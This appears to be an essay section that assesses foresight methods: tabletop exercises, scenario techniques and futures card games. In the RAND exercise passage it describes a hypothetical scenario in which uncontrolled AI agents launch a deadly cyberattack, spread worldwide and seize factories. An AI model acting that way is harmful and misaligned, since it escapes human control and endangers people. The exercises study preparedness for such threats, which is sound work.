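An organisation could test whether a workshop improves improvisation by training half its teams, then comparing how well the trained and untrained teams cope with a shock that the training didn't cover.

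### Taleb's objection

The name "black-swan workshop" is a contradiction, since nobody can list a black swan in advance. Taleb also raised a more serious, practical objection in a 2009 Harvard Business Review article with Daniel Goldstein and Mark Spitznagel. They argued that people who concentrate on a few extreme scenarios neglect other possibilities and become more vulnerable. They recommended reducing the damage that unforeseen events can do instead of trying to predict them.

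Defenders can accept most of this and still treat the invented event as a stand-in for events that nobody has imagined, much as a car maker drives a car into a concrete block without expecting its customers to hit one. On this view, the exercise is useful if the water company learns something that will help when another supply fails, even if it doesn't believe in the chlorine shortage.

This also means the group doesn't have to estimate the chance of the shock before starting. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds support for such an approach in the economist G. L. S. Shackle, whose work uses plausibility and extreme outcomes instead of probabilities. A group could choose a shock that would astonish it and do it great harm. It would still need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on the remedy.

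But the reply works only if preparing for the invented shock also prepares people for others, and crash tests show that it may not. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, repeated a driver's-side crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well in the original. Only one earned a good rating, because manufacturers had prepared more for the original test than for crashes in general.

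The water company can check how far its own precautions would carry over by listing them against several shocks:

| Precaution | Chlorine shortage | Month-long blackout | Cyberattack on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger store of chlorine | Helps | No help | No help |
| Generators and fuel | No help | Helps | No help |
| Staff who can run the works by hand | No help | Helps a little | Helps |
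| Bottled water and a plan to deliver it | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The bottled water helps every time because each shock can end in the same loss, a town without safe tap water. It would also help with causes that aren't in the table. In August 2014, toxins from algae in Lake Erie left nearly half a million people around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for about three days. Measures aimed at the final loss tend to help with more shocks than measures aimed at one cause. They usually only reduce the harm, though, since bottled water, for example, can't supply a hospital laundry.

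Preparing for one shock is poor preparation for another that looks similar but calls for the opposite response. After a chemical leak, people may be safest indoors with the windows shut, but after a gas leak they should get out. A town that has practised one response may carry it out quickly and wrongly in the other emergency.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game in which teams represent states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each team tries to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. The game began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gained firmer rules in 2019.

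TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all exports of computer chips to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips.

The players chose the ban, but the moderator decided its effects. Another moderator could have ruled that the ban slowed China down and changed little else, and the players would have drawn a different lesson.

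This makes the game's general findings harder to interpret. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races between teams were destabilising, that players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to keep them, and that computer security and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Since the rules and moderators determine how dangerous a race is, the first finding partly reflects the designers' existing beliefs. The agreements are more informative because players chose to make them, although players who broke them didn't have to answer to voters or allies or risk prison.

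### RAND's exercises

Since 2025 the RAND Corporation has run shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition but is close to what this field also calls advanced AI. Rich Girven of RAND reported that by autumn 2025 it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

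*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The sessions needed no preparation, and the players acted as senior American officials who had to advise the president on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

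The players wanted above all to know who was responsible, because each possible culprit called for a response incompatible with the other. They wanted to deter or pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait if it had attacked, but wanted its help to lock down networks if an AI was acting alone. A government that had rehearsed only a Chinese attack could therefore make a rogue AI harder to stop.

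They also looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans for disabling dangerous robots. "No-regret" is a slight overstatement, since isolating a data centre could also cut off a hospital that relies on it. The players asked for better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

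In the second turn, all four groups recommended a response that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. The designers had announced the attack, but only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed for this coordination.

One reason to repeat an exercise with different people is that a single session may miss a flaw. If each session has a one in four chance of exposing a particular flaw, four sessions have a 68 per cent chance of exposing it at least once, and ten have a 94 per cent chance.

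All 50 people in the four sessions played government principals, but only 7 held or had held that rank, and 33 were analysts. Analysts may well be better at spotting technical flaws, but their behavior is weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

### Who supplied the surprises

RAND has published similar accounts of other scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers Two Moonshots, a scenario about a race between China and the United States to reach AGI. A 2026 report with the same main title, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, covers Viral Uplift, a scenario about biological weapons with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

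The table separates what the designers put into each scenario from what the players contributed.

| Exercise | Sessions | Surprises from the designers | Contributions from the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents, not a state, are behind a deadly cyberattack | One group saw that it might have no safe way to communicate |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in a year, then an American company claims to have reached it | They disagreed about whether to race China or seek an understanding with it |
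| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race to get similar weapons | They made better biological surveillance and early warning the top priority |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals exploit a state-backed AI model, then a rival appears with few safeguards and weights that anyone can download | They spent time debating whether they faced a crisis, and asked for thresholds agreed in advance |

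Nearly all the discontinuities came from the designers. The players mostly pointed out gaps in the response and disagreed about what to do. RAND's method encourages this, because its notetakers listen for key issues, missing capabilities and plans that need writing. If a player imagined a completely different catastrophe, the idea might be left out of the report.

Some of the players' requests were also unsurprising. Public health experts had asked for better early warning of pandemics long before anyone worried about AI-designed viruses. The advice may still be good, but it is weak evidence that the exercise revealed anything new.

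The finding that governments need to be able to judge AI systems for themselves is better supported, because it came up after quite different shocks. Players facing the rogue agents wanted to analyse AI models quickly. Predd and colleagues report that players in Two Moonshots needed to know whether the technical claims were true, and Shamir and colleagues found that the European officials had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. A technical team that could answer such questions would be useful in all three crises. However, RAND helped to design all three exercises and put uncertainty about AI into each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

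None of these exercises included a comparison group of similar officials who discussed AI for two hours without a scripted shock. Smith and colleagues suggest a different comparison, in which future players would face the same attack with a new ability, such as a quick way to trace its source. If they still chose incompatible responses, faster attribution would be less useful than players in the first four sessions thought.

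## Exercises that require participants to include the absurd

In RAND's exercises, the designers supplied nearly all the shocks and the players reacted to them, but other exercises require participants to come up with the absurd ideas themselves. The usual justification is Dator's law: "Any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous."

Dator (1995), in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, half-jokingly calls this a law and explains it. New technologies let people behave in new ways that clash with values formed around older technologies. People find the results obscene, impossible or stupid at first, and later find them normal. Dator concludes that the future most people consider most likely is often one of the least likely.

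Dator also admits that some ideas deserve the ridicule they get. He says futurists must make a ridiculous idea plausible enough to act on by gathering evidence for it and writing alternative scenarios of how it might develop.

The law is false as a claim about every useful idea. Kahn and Wiener's population projection didn't have to seem ridiculous to be useful to anyone planning for the year 2000. Voros explains on The Voroscope that an idea that doesn't seem ridiculous isn't new enough to stretch our thinking. This claim is easier to defend, but only because it narrows "useful" to "useful for changing how people think".

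### Choosing ideas because they sound ridiculous

The law doesn't establish how many ridiculous ideas are useful. Suppose a group has 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are useful. If those 10 and 490 others look ridiculous, only 2% of the ridiculous ideas are useful.

| What the group keeps | Ideas kept | Useful ideas | Share that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Only ideas that look ridiculous | 500 | 10 | 2% |
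| Only ideas that look sensible | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Ridiculous ideas that also pass a check of causes and evidence | 57 | 8 | 14% |

Choosing the ridiculous ideas raises the share of useful ones only from 1 to 2 per cent. The check in the last row raises it much more, even though it wrongly rejects two of the 10 useful ideas and lets through a tenth of the 490 useless ones. Dator's demand for evidence is therefore more useful to this group than the law itself.

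The law works better as a warning. A group that throws out every ridiculous idea loses all 10 useful ones and cannot get them back.

These results assume that the law has no exceptions. If only five of the 10 useful ideas looked ridiculous, the group would find five among 495 ridiculous ideas, or 1 per cent, which is no better than picking at random.

Requiring absurdity can also weaken the filter. If the group invents another 500 ridiculous ideas on request and all of them are useless, the share of useful ones falls back to 1 per cent. The law can't establish whether people produce better ideas when told to be strange, but experiments on creativity can test this.

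### The Manoa method

Another way to get a strange future is to start with ordinary facts and follow their consequences a long way. Wendy Schultz developed the Manoa method at the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies to build scenarios set at least 25 years ahead. A change that few people have noticed today may need that long to mature.

*Roads Less Travelled* (Curry and Schultz, 2016) describes the five steps and a trial of the method. The trial used material from a project on the future of civil society (charities, clubs and other voluntary groups) in Britain and Ireland.

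1. Choose three to five emerging changes that have little to do with each other. The trial group chose new kinds of spirituality, mass surveillance, and long, healthy lives.
2. Take each change separately and work out its effects, then the effects of those effects. Participants draw these in rings around the change, in a diagram called a futures wheel. If people stay healthy and don't retire, for example, younger workers wait longer for promotion and resent it. The instructions also ask for backlashes, such as people going to great lengths to live out of sight of the cameras.
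3. Compare the wheels to see how the changes affect each other. The group thought that a spiritual revival might calm the public argument about surveillance, and that older people would develop a "grey spiritualism" of their own.
4. Check the scenario against an ethnographic inventory, a list of features that any society has, such as beliefs and social structures, and fill in whatever is missing.
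5. Sum up the scenario in a title or a metaphor.

In this method, participants ask what each change will look like when it is mature, which is not the same as pushing it to an extreme. Electricity is a mature technology, and most people who use it hardly think about it. A group that pushed surveillance to its extreme would probably arrive at the police state familiar from novels. The group could discover more by asking what happens when cameras are as ordinary as light switches.

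Comparing the wheels is the hard part, because three wheels with 20 effects each contain 1,200 pairs of effects from different wheels, and a group can discuss only a few of them. Participants in the trial were lively while they drew the wheels but lost energy when they had to connect them. Curry and Schultz could not tell whether this was because the task was difficult or because of the late hour.

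They tried three other methods on the same material, including the 2×2 matrix, in which a group picks two important uncertainties and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations of their outcomes. Participants found the matrix scenarios coherent but not startling, and the Manoa scenario vivid and provocative. This suggests that the Manoa method can produce futures that feel different from the present.

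This evidence is thin, though. Schultz was judging her own method, the participants were Curry's colleagues and some guests, and they had time for only three of the five steps and a single scenario. The scenario described a future society but not its civil society, because the method leaves the client's subject until afterwards. Nobody tested whether the vivid details would help a charity make a better decision.

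In a different exercise, participants listed things that people commonly say about the future. One of these, "by 2025 we'll all be collecting money on the internet", was among the most accurate statements in the trial. It has largely come true, and it can't have sounded very ridiculous when Curry and Schultz first published their results in 2009.

Pereira, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *From fAIrplay to climate wars*, used the Manoa Mash-up, a later version of the method, in a five-day workshop in May 2019. The 19 participants included three fiction writers. The workshop was about two possible responses to climate change: taking carbon dioxide out of the air and reflecting sunlight back into space.

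Each group started with small existing developments, such as universal basic income, imagined them fully grown and built a distant future from them. It then worked out a path from the present to that future, much as intelligence analysts do in "What if?" analysis. At unpredictable moments the facilitator threw physical wild cards at the groups. The surprises included a collapse of the permafrost. The groups also marked the points at which a different decision would have led to a different future.

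The workshop identified four things that climate scenarios usually leave out:

- how motivated people are to cut emissions
- moral hazard, the danger that a technical remedy makes people less willing to cut them
- social unrest
- trust in institutions

These suggestions are useful to people who build climate models, but they aren't strange. Researchers had been arguing about moral hazard and sunlight reflection for years. A few critics might have quickly written the same list by asking what the models left out. The workshop also led to an online game, *Survive the Century*, which more than 15,000 people played in its first two weeks. The scenarios evidently entertained people, which helps if the aim is to get the public to think about climate policy.

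### Borrowing from science fiction

Foresight teams sometimes use the strange worlds that novelists have already imagined. The iKnow project screened many science-fiction books for wild cards and weak signals and invited writers to its workshops. Hauptman and Steinmüller report, without giving figures, that the items found this way were "not so different" in quality from those from other sources.

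This apparent evidence against the idea that stranger sources give better wild cards may be due mostly to how the items were selected. If the same team keeps the most interesting items from every source, those items will be of similar quality even when the sources aren't. A fairer test would compare everything found in an hour of reading novels with everything found in an hour of reading research journals.

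Novels also need a lot of interpretation. Hauptman and Steinmüller's example is a trilogy by Nancy Kress in which some people never sleep. A reader could take the sleepless as a satire on people who sleep less and less, a forecast of human evolution, or a complaint about mental overload. Each reading would give a planner something different to watch. Hauptman and Steinmüller warn that people who look for inspiring ideas in science fiction will always find them, but may only be finding their own prejudices.

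The team at FESTOS, the project on the criminal use of new technologies, wrote its own fiction. The team thought several technologies might one day combine to produce everyday objects that repair themselves and receive upgrades remotely. In the wild card, a hostile signal makes these objects destroy themselves instead of repairing themselves.

At a workshop, someone mentioned in passing that criminals might sell such objects on the black market. The team later changed this to a flea market, where people buy old things that survived because they contain no such technology. This became the setting for a story, "At the flea market".

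The setting makes the wild card easier to use because it draws attention to what still works after the attack, which is whatever cannot receive the signal. A manager could ask what would still work in an ordinary office after a similar failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Although this was an accident, it broke the same assumption, that a remote update makes things safer. Computer security specialists already knew about this danger, so the story would have been useful for explaining it to other people.

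Hauptman and Steinmüller point out that fiction introduces a bias, because a novelist looks for the most dramatic outcome while a planner needs plausible ones. They add that stories can contain hidden value judgements, and that the FESTOS writers had to avoid disparaging the new technology. They recommend having a few experts review each story, but not too many, because contradictory comments can ruin it.

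### The French Red Team

In 2019 the French defence ministry launched the Red Team Défense, a group of science-fiction authors, scriptwriters and illustrators who imagined threats to France between 2030 and 2060. *La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022) describes the project from the organisers' side. The writers had no military experience. Scientists and officers briefed them, and the defence minister, Florence Parly, told them to astonish the armed forces and shake them out of their habits.

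*Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire* (Fayet and Férey, 2023) explains why an army might want outsiders for this. Most officers have had similar training, and they depend on their superiors' ratings for promotion, which discourages criticism. Fayet and Férey cite an American study in which the most highly rated senior officers were the least inclined to try new ideas. A novelist doesn't depend on such ratings. But they also describe a US Army handbook that counters conformity by having people write down their arguments before a discussion and give feedback anonymously. Those measures are cheaper than commissioning fiction and don't require anyone to say anything absurd.

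The Red Team's writers were not free to be absurd either. They started from assumptions that people had treated as unthinkable, but Roussié and colleagues rule out the impossible and, still more firmly, the zany. They think an audience that doesn't believe a scenario will spend the whole discussion arguing about whether it could happen. This is a serious practical objection to deliberately implausible scenarios, though a facilitator can answer it by saying at the start that the scenario is impossible and is meant to expose assumptions, as with the hospital in a city where nobody sleeps. But officers who have to justify buying a submarine may want a scenario closer to a real threat.

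"P-Nation", one of the first scenarios, begins with ecological disasters in the 2030s. Millions of people flee, and states turn many of them away. The refugees gather in floating shanty towns, along with people who refused to let their governments implant them with tracking chips. The towns form a nation without territory, which survives partly through piracy, cyberattacks and coastal raids.

In "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold", people retreat into closed digital communities, each with its own version of reality. *Menaces du futur* (2023), a press release from the Ministère des Armées, presents two later scenarios, one about a conflict over resources in space and the other about implants that instantly give people new skills. The ministry counts four seasons of work.

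It is hard to say whether any of this changed French defence policy, because part of the work is secret and outsiders can't compare the plans before and after. As evidence of P-Nation's relevance, Roussié and colleagues cite a new military energy strategy and a report on climate change and armed forces, which the ministry had requested and which came out in January 2021. But Parly had presented the strategy about four months before the report, and so before P-Nation's public launch in December 2020. The ministry was evidently already thinking about climate and energy.

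Checking the scenarios against later events won't settle the matter either. The article *The French army's Red Team program* interprets the stories as attempts to provoke action that stops them from coming true. If no pirate nation appears, the army may have prevented it, or it may not have been going to appear anyway.

The political scientist Eric Sangar is more concerned about the programme's influence on the public. The first book of scenarios became a bestseller and received admiring press coverage. In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, Sangar (2025) argues that the stories make civilian institutions look helpless and the army indispensable. In "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold", for example, the civilian state can't act, so the army breaks up the closed communities and reunites the country.

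Sangar's evidence comes from the stories and their reception, and doesn't show that readers came to want a more powerful army. Still, the criticism suggests why commissioned fiction is likely to be limited in its strangeness. A defence ministry that asks for threats will mostly get futures in which it is needed. Its writers have less reason to imagine a France that no longer needs an army, although that would be a larger break with the present than a future with pirates.

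### Strange worlds with advanced AI

The Red Team's scenario about instant skills, "Facing the Hydra", came out in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT. Its theme is what happens when anyone can gain expert knowledge instantly. Although the scenario isn't about AI, this is also one of the main questions about advanced AI.

In the scenario, an implant called the eshu lets its owner absorb new knowledge instantly. The effect is reversible and doesn't affect the owner's will. The implants spread until most people in some regions have one. Civilians can then load military knowledge and become an army, called the Hydra because it can replace its members as fast as it loses them. Later the implants let their owners communicate directly and act almost as one body, without a central command.

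A planner who finds the implant far-fetched can ask how much of the story would still hold if the knowledge came from an AI system on a phone. The comparison below is an illustration, not part of the scenario.

| The Hydra scenario | With an AI system on a phone |
|---|---|
| A civilian gains military skills at once | The civilian gets expert instructions at once but still has to practise |
| New volunteers replace losses immediately | This works best for tasks that depend mainly on knowledge, such as planning or programming |
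| The implant leaves its owner's will untouched | The system's advice may influence what its users want to do |
| Members coordinate without a centre | Whoever runs the system may be able to switch it off, unless members run their own copies |

Even without the implant, the assumption that an enemy needs years to train specialists remains doubtful. The comparison also raises questions missing from the original story, such as who controls the system. A defence ministry could investigate both without believing in the eshu, by measuring how much faster untrained people learn a task with an AI system than without one.

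Some exercises make advanced AI the starting assumption. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a worldbuilding contest set in 2045. Entrants had to assume that artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years. They wrote a year-by-year timeline to 2045, stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers to questions about how their world worked.

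Many AI experts in 2022 expected AGI to take longer than that, so the contest made people think through a future they might otherwise have dismissed. The timeline also required them to explain how the world got there, which is close to what Dator asks futurists to do with a ridiculous idea. But the rules kept a comfortable assumption by requiring a hopeful world with no major wars or other global catastrophes. This suited a contest meant to encourage hopeful visions, but it excluded many of the discontinuities people worry about most.

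The Manoa method can help with this because it combines advanced AI with unrelated changes. Suppose a finance ministry starts with AI that does most expert work, an ageing population and a housing shortage. On the AI wheel, companies employ fewer highly paid professionals. On the ageing wheel, the state pays more pensions. Together, these create a problem that neither wheel shows alone, because income tax from well-paid workers helps to pay for the pensions. On the housing wheel, banks have given the same professionals large 30-year loans, assuming that their salaries will last.

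Nobody in this group has to say anything absurd. The ministry can look up how much of its tax revenue comes from the professions most exposed to AI, and ask the banks how much those professionals owe on their homes.

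## Card games that deal out random futures

People who use the Manoa method choose which changes to start from, so they can avoid any that bore or upset them. A random-prompt generator takes away some of that choice. The generator, which can be a deck of cards or a computer program, combines elements at random, and people then have to imagine a future that contains all of them.

One of the most widely used card games is The Thing From The Future, which the futurist Stuart Candy and the games scholar Jeff Watson published in 2014. Players use its cards to invent objects that might exist one day. Candy explains its origin in an interview, indienova's *Bio of Stuart Candy*. He and Watson were planning a one-day event in Toronto where people would make future products out of cheap goods and fill a vending machine with them, and they needed a way to generate ideas. Participants had to build somebody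 else's idea.

### The cards and the rules

*The Thing From The Future* (Candy and Watson, 2015) contains the rules and 192 cards in four suits to print at home.

| Suit | What it decides | Cards | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc | The type of future and how far away it is | 24 | Collapse, a decade |
| Terrain | The place or subject | 57 | The Zoo, Old Age, Robots |
| Object | The kind of thing to describe | 57 | Passport, Law, Snack |
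| Mood | How it feels to come across the thing | 54 | Disgust, Relief, Zen |

The Arc suit pairs Dator's four types of future with six dates between "a few years" and "a millennium" away. In a growth future, "progress" has continued. In a collapse future, society has broken down. In a discipline future, people have deliberately coordinated or imposed order, and in a transformation future, a profound historical change has taken place.

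Multiplying the number of cards in each of the four suits gives 24 × 57 × 57 × 54, or 4,210,704 prompts. The printed rules give a lower figure, "over 3.7 million", which would fit a deck with 54 cards in each of the last three suits.

In a group game, each player starts with 12 cards. The dealer lays one down, and the players take turns adding a card from a suit that isn't yet on the table, until the suits' initials spell ATOM. Anyone who can't add a card draws one. Everyone then silently writes a short description of an object that fits all four cards and shares it with the group. Whoever wrote the group's favourite wins the cards on the table, and the player with the most cards at the end wins the game.

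In one round at the MIT Media Lab, the prompt combined a growth future a few years away, the zoo, a beverage and disgust. A player invented ZooShooters, a drink from an animal rights group that makes the drinker feel the suffering of a caged animal.

### A round about AI

The 2015 deck has no card for AI. Robots and Drones come closest, but a wildcard in the Terrain suit lets a player name any subject. Suppose a player uses it for AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks for people with little supervision, and the other cards are "Discipline, a decade", Passport and Relief. Three players might answer like this:

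- An AI agent must show a digital passport before it can sign a contract. The passport names the company that will pay for any damage, so a shopkeeper is relieved when an unfamiliar agent has one.
- A passport proves that its owner is human. A mother is relieved when the caller who sounds like her son can show it.
- An agent's passport has an unflattering photograph, and the agent is relieved when the border guard doesn't laugh.

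The third answer could easily win, because the rules call for the most "interesting, funny or thought-provoking" ideas and the group picks its favourite. The first would be more useful to a bank because it breaks the assumption that staff can always find out who is responsible for a customer's actions. The bank could check this by asking staff how they would trace the owner of an agent that applied for a loan. But the rules don't require players to look for a broken assumption or a way to check it, so a facilitator would have to add that step.

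Changing only the type of future produces quite different versions of the first idea:

| Type of future | The agent's passport |
|---|---|
| Growth | Companies issue it so that agents can trade faster |
| Collapse | A town issues it on paper because forgers have made its digital records useless |
| Discipline | The state requires every agent to carry one |
| Transformation | A country issues it to agents that it accepts as residents with rights |

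In all four versions, somebody has the authority to issue passports and somebody else checks them. That assumption comes from the Object card, which, like the other cards, names something already familiar in 2015. Players who want to imagine a world without passports therefore have to work against the prompt.

### Why the deck has this structure

In *Gaming Futures Literacy*, Candy explains that the suits work at different levels of detail. The Arc card describes a whole society, the Terrain card narrows the view to one part of it, and the Object card to a single thing. Players therefore move quickly from an abstract idea such as "collapse" to something specific, which normally takes futurists and designers much longer. The Mood card adds feelings, which Candy thinks foresight exercises often neglect.

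Any card in one suit also makes sense with any card in the others. Other people have made decks in which several suits work at the same level, such as "user", "location" and "theme". Candy finds that these decks tend to produce prompts that are more eccentric or contradict themselves.

The basic idea resembles morphological analysis, an older technique in which analysts list the options for each part of a problem and examine the combinations. Analysts normally discard combinations whose options can't occur together, but Candy and Watson's players have to find a way to make the combination they are dealt work, which is harder to do well but much more fun.

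Candy also believes that limits help the imagination, and that card players are used to accepting the hand they get. People in an ordinary scenario workshop often argue with the premise, as the French Red Team's organisers feared. Calling the exercise a game makes it easier for them to go along with an odd premise. Candy admits that more conservative organisations may not value playful thinking.

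Candy adds that if Dator's law is true, the cards have "high potential for yielding useful ideas", though the law doesn't establish what share of ridiculous ideas are useful.

### The simpler edition

Players of the first version had to combine five pieces of information, because the Arc card contained both a type and a date. They regularly forgot one, and the mood was often an afterthought. In 2017 Candy and Watson released a version with three suits, called Future, Thing and Theme. Words printed on the cards join the three into a phrase, and each deck includes blanks for players to fill in.

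The new deck can produce nearly 40,000 prompts, about 99 per cent fewer than the millions possible before, and Candy considers it more playable. A group playing 20 rounds would hardly notice the difference, so the number of possible prompts was never a good measure of the game's value.

The Future suit now has many more options than Dator's four types. Some describe a society, such as "Postnational" or "Regimented", while others describe a style or feeling, such as "Steampunk" or "Funny". Naming a style or feeling makes the mood harder to forget, but players can't tell from "Funny" how society has changed. A player who draws it may imagine the same future they would have without the card.

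### What chance changes

Under the 2015 rules, players still have some choice. A hand of 12 contains on average one or two Arc cards and three or four from each of the other suits, so they can usually avoid a setting they dislike. To leave the prompt entirely to chance, they would have to shuffle each suit separately and turn over the top card of each.

In *The Change Game*, a master's thesis at OCAD University in Toronto, Luba (2017) borrowed the Arc cards for a storytelling game. One player changes a true statement, such as "Some people trust other people", into something like "Nobody trusts anybody". The others have two minutes to invent a story about how that change leads to the future on their card.

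At first each player held four of the 24 future cards and chose one. Some players repeatedly chose growth, and others avoided collapse. Luba then dealt each player a single card, so they had to tell stories they would otherwise have skipped. Six of the 24 cards are growth cards, which helps explain the effect. A hand of four contains at least one growth card 71 per cent of the time, but a single card is a growth card only 25 per cent of the time.

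Chance has less influence on how people respond to the prompt, so a group can keep telling the same few kinds of story even with four million prompts available. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking and has Candy as a fellow, says that the constraints let players break out of their usual patterns. A teacher in Finland reported a more mixed experience in a comment on Candy's blog. After playing, a class of futures students noticed that they kept returning to the same kinds of story, including dark humour and "superficial realism".

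Candy replied that seeing these habits recur is one of the game's main benefits for teaching. That is a good use for the game, but it depends on the discussion afterwards, because players have to recognise a habit before they can address it.

Designers also decide in advance which futures can come up. A quarter of the Arc cards are about collapse, and a third are set at least a century from now. These proportions come from giving every type and date the same number of cards, not from estimates of what is likely. A designer would have to weight the draw to make likelier futures come up more often.

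The choice of settings matters just as much. Players who draw the Terrain card at random and reshuffle each time need 20 rounds for a slightly better than even chance of getting Robots or Drones. In *The Thing From The Future*, a method sheet for a Zurich course, Rehorek (2025) recommends the game as a warm-up for scenario work and allows 15 to 30 minutes a round. At that pace, 20 rounds would take five to ten hours. A ministry interested in AI would do better to fix the setting and draw the other cards at random.

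Some designers limit the range of futures on purpose. In *The Thing From a Radical Future* (2024), an adaptation of the game, players imagine everyday objects from a time "beyond capitalism and crisis", such as a library card from a society without prisons. This may help people picture a future they want, but it won't help them prepare for one in which governments build more prisons.

Luba ran into the same problem by accident. The first version of The Change Game had 93 prewritten changes, which Luba came to see as reflecting one person's biases and experience. The final version has 50 true statements for players to change themselves. This gives players more freedom, but none of the new cards mentions AI, while one of the original cards was about AI becoming a seamless part of human life.

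### Decks made from scanned evidence

Other decks start with developments that horizon scanners have already found. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a joint foresight effort of the EU's institutions, has turned its horizon scanning into more than 100 cards. Its *Horizon Scanning Signal Cards* sort them into eight kinds of novelty, each with a set question. For an "extreme" signal, players ask what happens when someone pushes it to the limit. For a "hack", an unintended use of a tool or system, they ask how it could hack our systems.

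In the longest exercise, which takes two to three hours, groups of four to seven people pick three signals that make them curious. They imagine that all three have become mainstream, write a newspaper headline from that world, and trace its effects in two steps, much like a futures wheel. Finally, they ask which consequences need more analysis or action now. The organisers can choose cards to suit the subject, but ESPAS says random selection often gives the best variety.

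A group could use three of the cards to discuss AI. "Digital Co-workers" describes AI as a member of an office team, "Employee Digital Twin" describes avatars that copy a real worker's face and voice, and "Grief Tech" describes chatbots that imitate the dead. The group might combine them in the headline "Insurer promotes its late head of claims", then check whether employment contracts specify who controls a worker's avatar after the worker resigns or dies.

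This future is as odd as most of those from The Thing From The Future, but each part of it has some basis in the present. In 2011, iKnow's researchers had to imagine software agents modelled on dead relatives, whereas ESPAS could describe services that already existed. A hundred cards provide 161,700 sets of three, so a group won't run out of combinations.

Evidence-based cards leave out whatever the scanners missed, and three real developments may be unrelated. Players also have to check the facts. One card says that a market in financial services offered by ordinary companies will grow "fivefold", from $200 million to $1.3 billion, which is six and a half times. A free prompt avoids this problem because it makes no factual claims.

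### Thousands of cards from the public

Players wrote the cards themselves in Signtific Lab, an online game from the Institute for the Future (IFTF), an American research organisation. Each card was a short idea about the future that other players could respond to. IFTF developed the platform to help the government anticipate problems that new science and technology might cause, and in early trials it looked for outliers, ideas far from what most people expected.

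IFTF's *Signtific Lab* (2009) gives figures for three public games about space, which it ran at technology conferences:

| Game | Registered players | Cards played | Cards per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington, February 2009 | 315 | 3,466 | 11.0 |
| Hannover, March 2009 | 100 | 875 | 8.8 |
| San Jose, March 2009 | 200 | 1,700 | 8.5 |

The game was clearly good at getting people to contribute, with 6,041 cards in all. But the figures don't show how many ideas were outliers, or whether any of those were useful. Reading every card for 30 seconds would take about 50 hours, and someone would then have to decide which deserved more attention. The organisers of a large game therefore face much the same sorting problem as people running a horizon scan.

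### How little testing there has been

In March 2026, Oliver Lauenstein, a member of the German foresight community, began asking colleagues for examples of foresight games, and he collected more than 170. According to Futures Garden's *Future Games*, which presents a selection of them, Lauenstein observed that most games made specifically for foresight are storytelling prompts presented as games. They work well in workshops, but people are unlikely to play them at home for fun.

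Players are rarely penalised for a bad idea when responding to a storytelling prompt. In The Thing From The Future, a player can win with an impossible object if everyone likes it. Futures Garden says that card decks became the usual format because they are cheap to make, easy to adapt and suitable for almost any workshop. None of these reasons concerns the quality of the ideas. At least three other decks in its selection are also adapted from Candy and Watson's work, so the list contains fewer distinct methods than it seems to.

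Luba's thesis is one of the few attempts to study such games with players. Sessions usually had about an hour of play, followed by interviews of five to ten minutes each. Playtesters made encouraging comments, including that the game "exercises a muscle we don't often use". But Luba both designed and evaluated the game, with feedback and direction from Candy. The change from four cards to one is the most convincing result because it concerns what players did rather than what they said, though it comes from informal observation during development, not from an experiment.

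The other OCAD thesis has more numerical data but less evidence about imagination. For *How mutable is the future*, Oliveira and Matharu (2019) designed a board game in which players build a colony on Mars while cards introduce threats and uncertainties. They ran three sessions, with four, three and seven players, and recorded every turn. They scored how far, how fast and how often each colony moved between growth, collapse, discipline and transformation.

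The 14 players were spread across sessions that each used a different mode of play, so there is only one example of each mode. The scores measure how the colony fared under Oliveira and Matharu's rules, not whether the players became better at thinking about real futures. The designers also prepared an online form for players to fill in during the game, but the players found it distracting and skipped it.

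Neither thesis compared players with similar people who had discussed the future without a game, and neither tested whether the effects lasted. Thousands of people have played The Thing From The Future, and the Association of Professional Futurists has given it an award, but neither fact shows that the game improves players' ideas. Candy acknowledged in *Gaming Futures Literacy* that a deeper study of how the suits and cards affect players' ideas "awaits another time".

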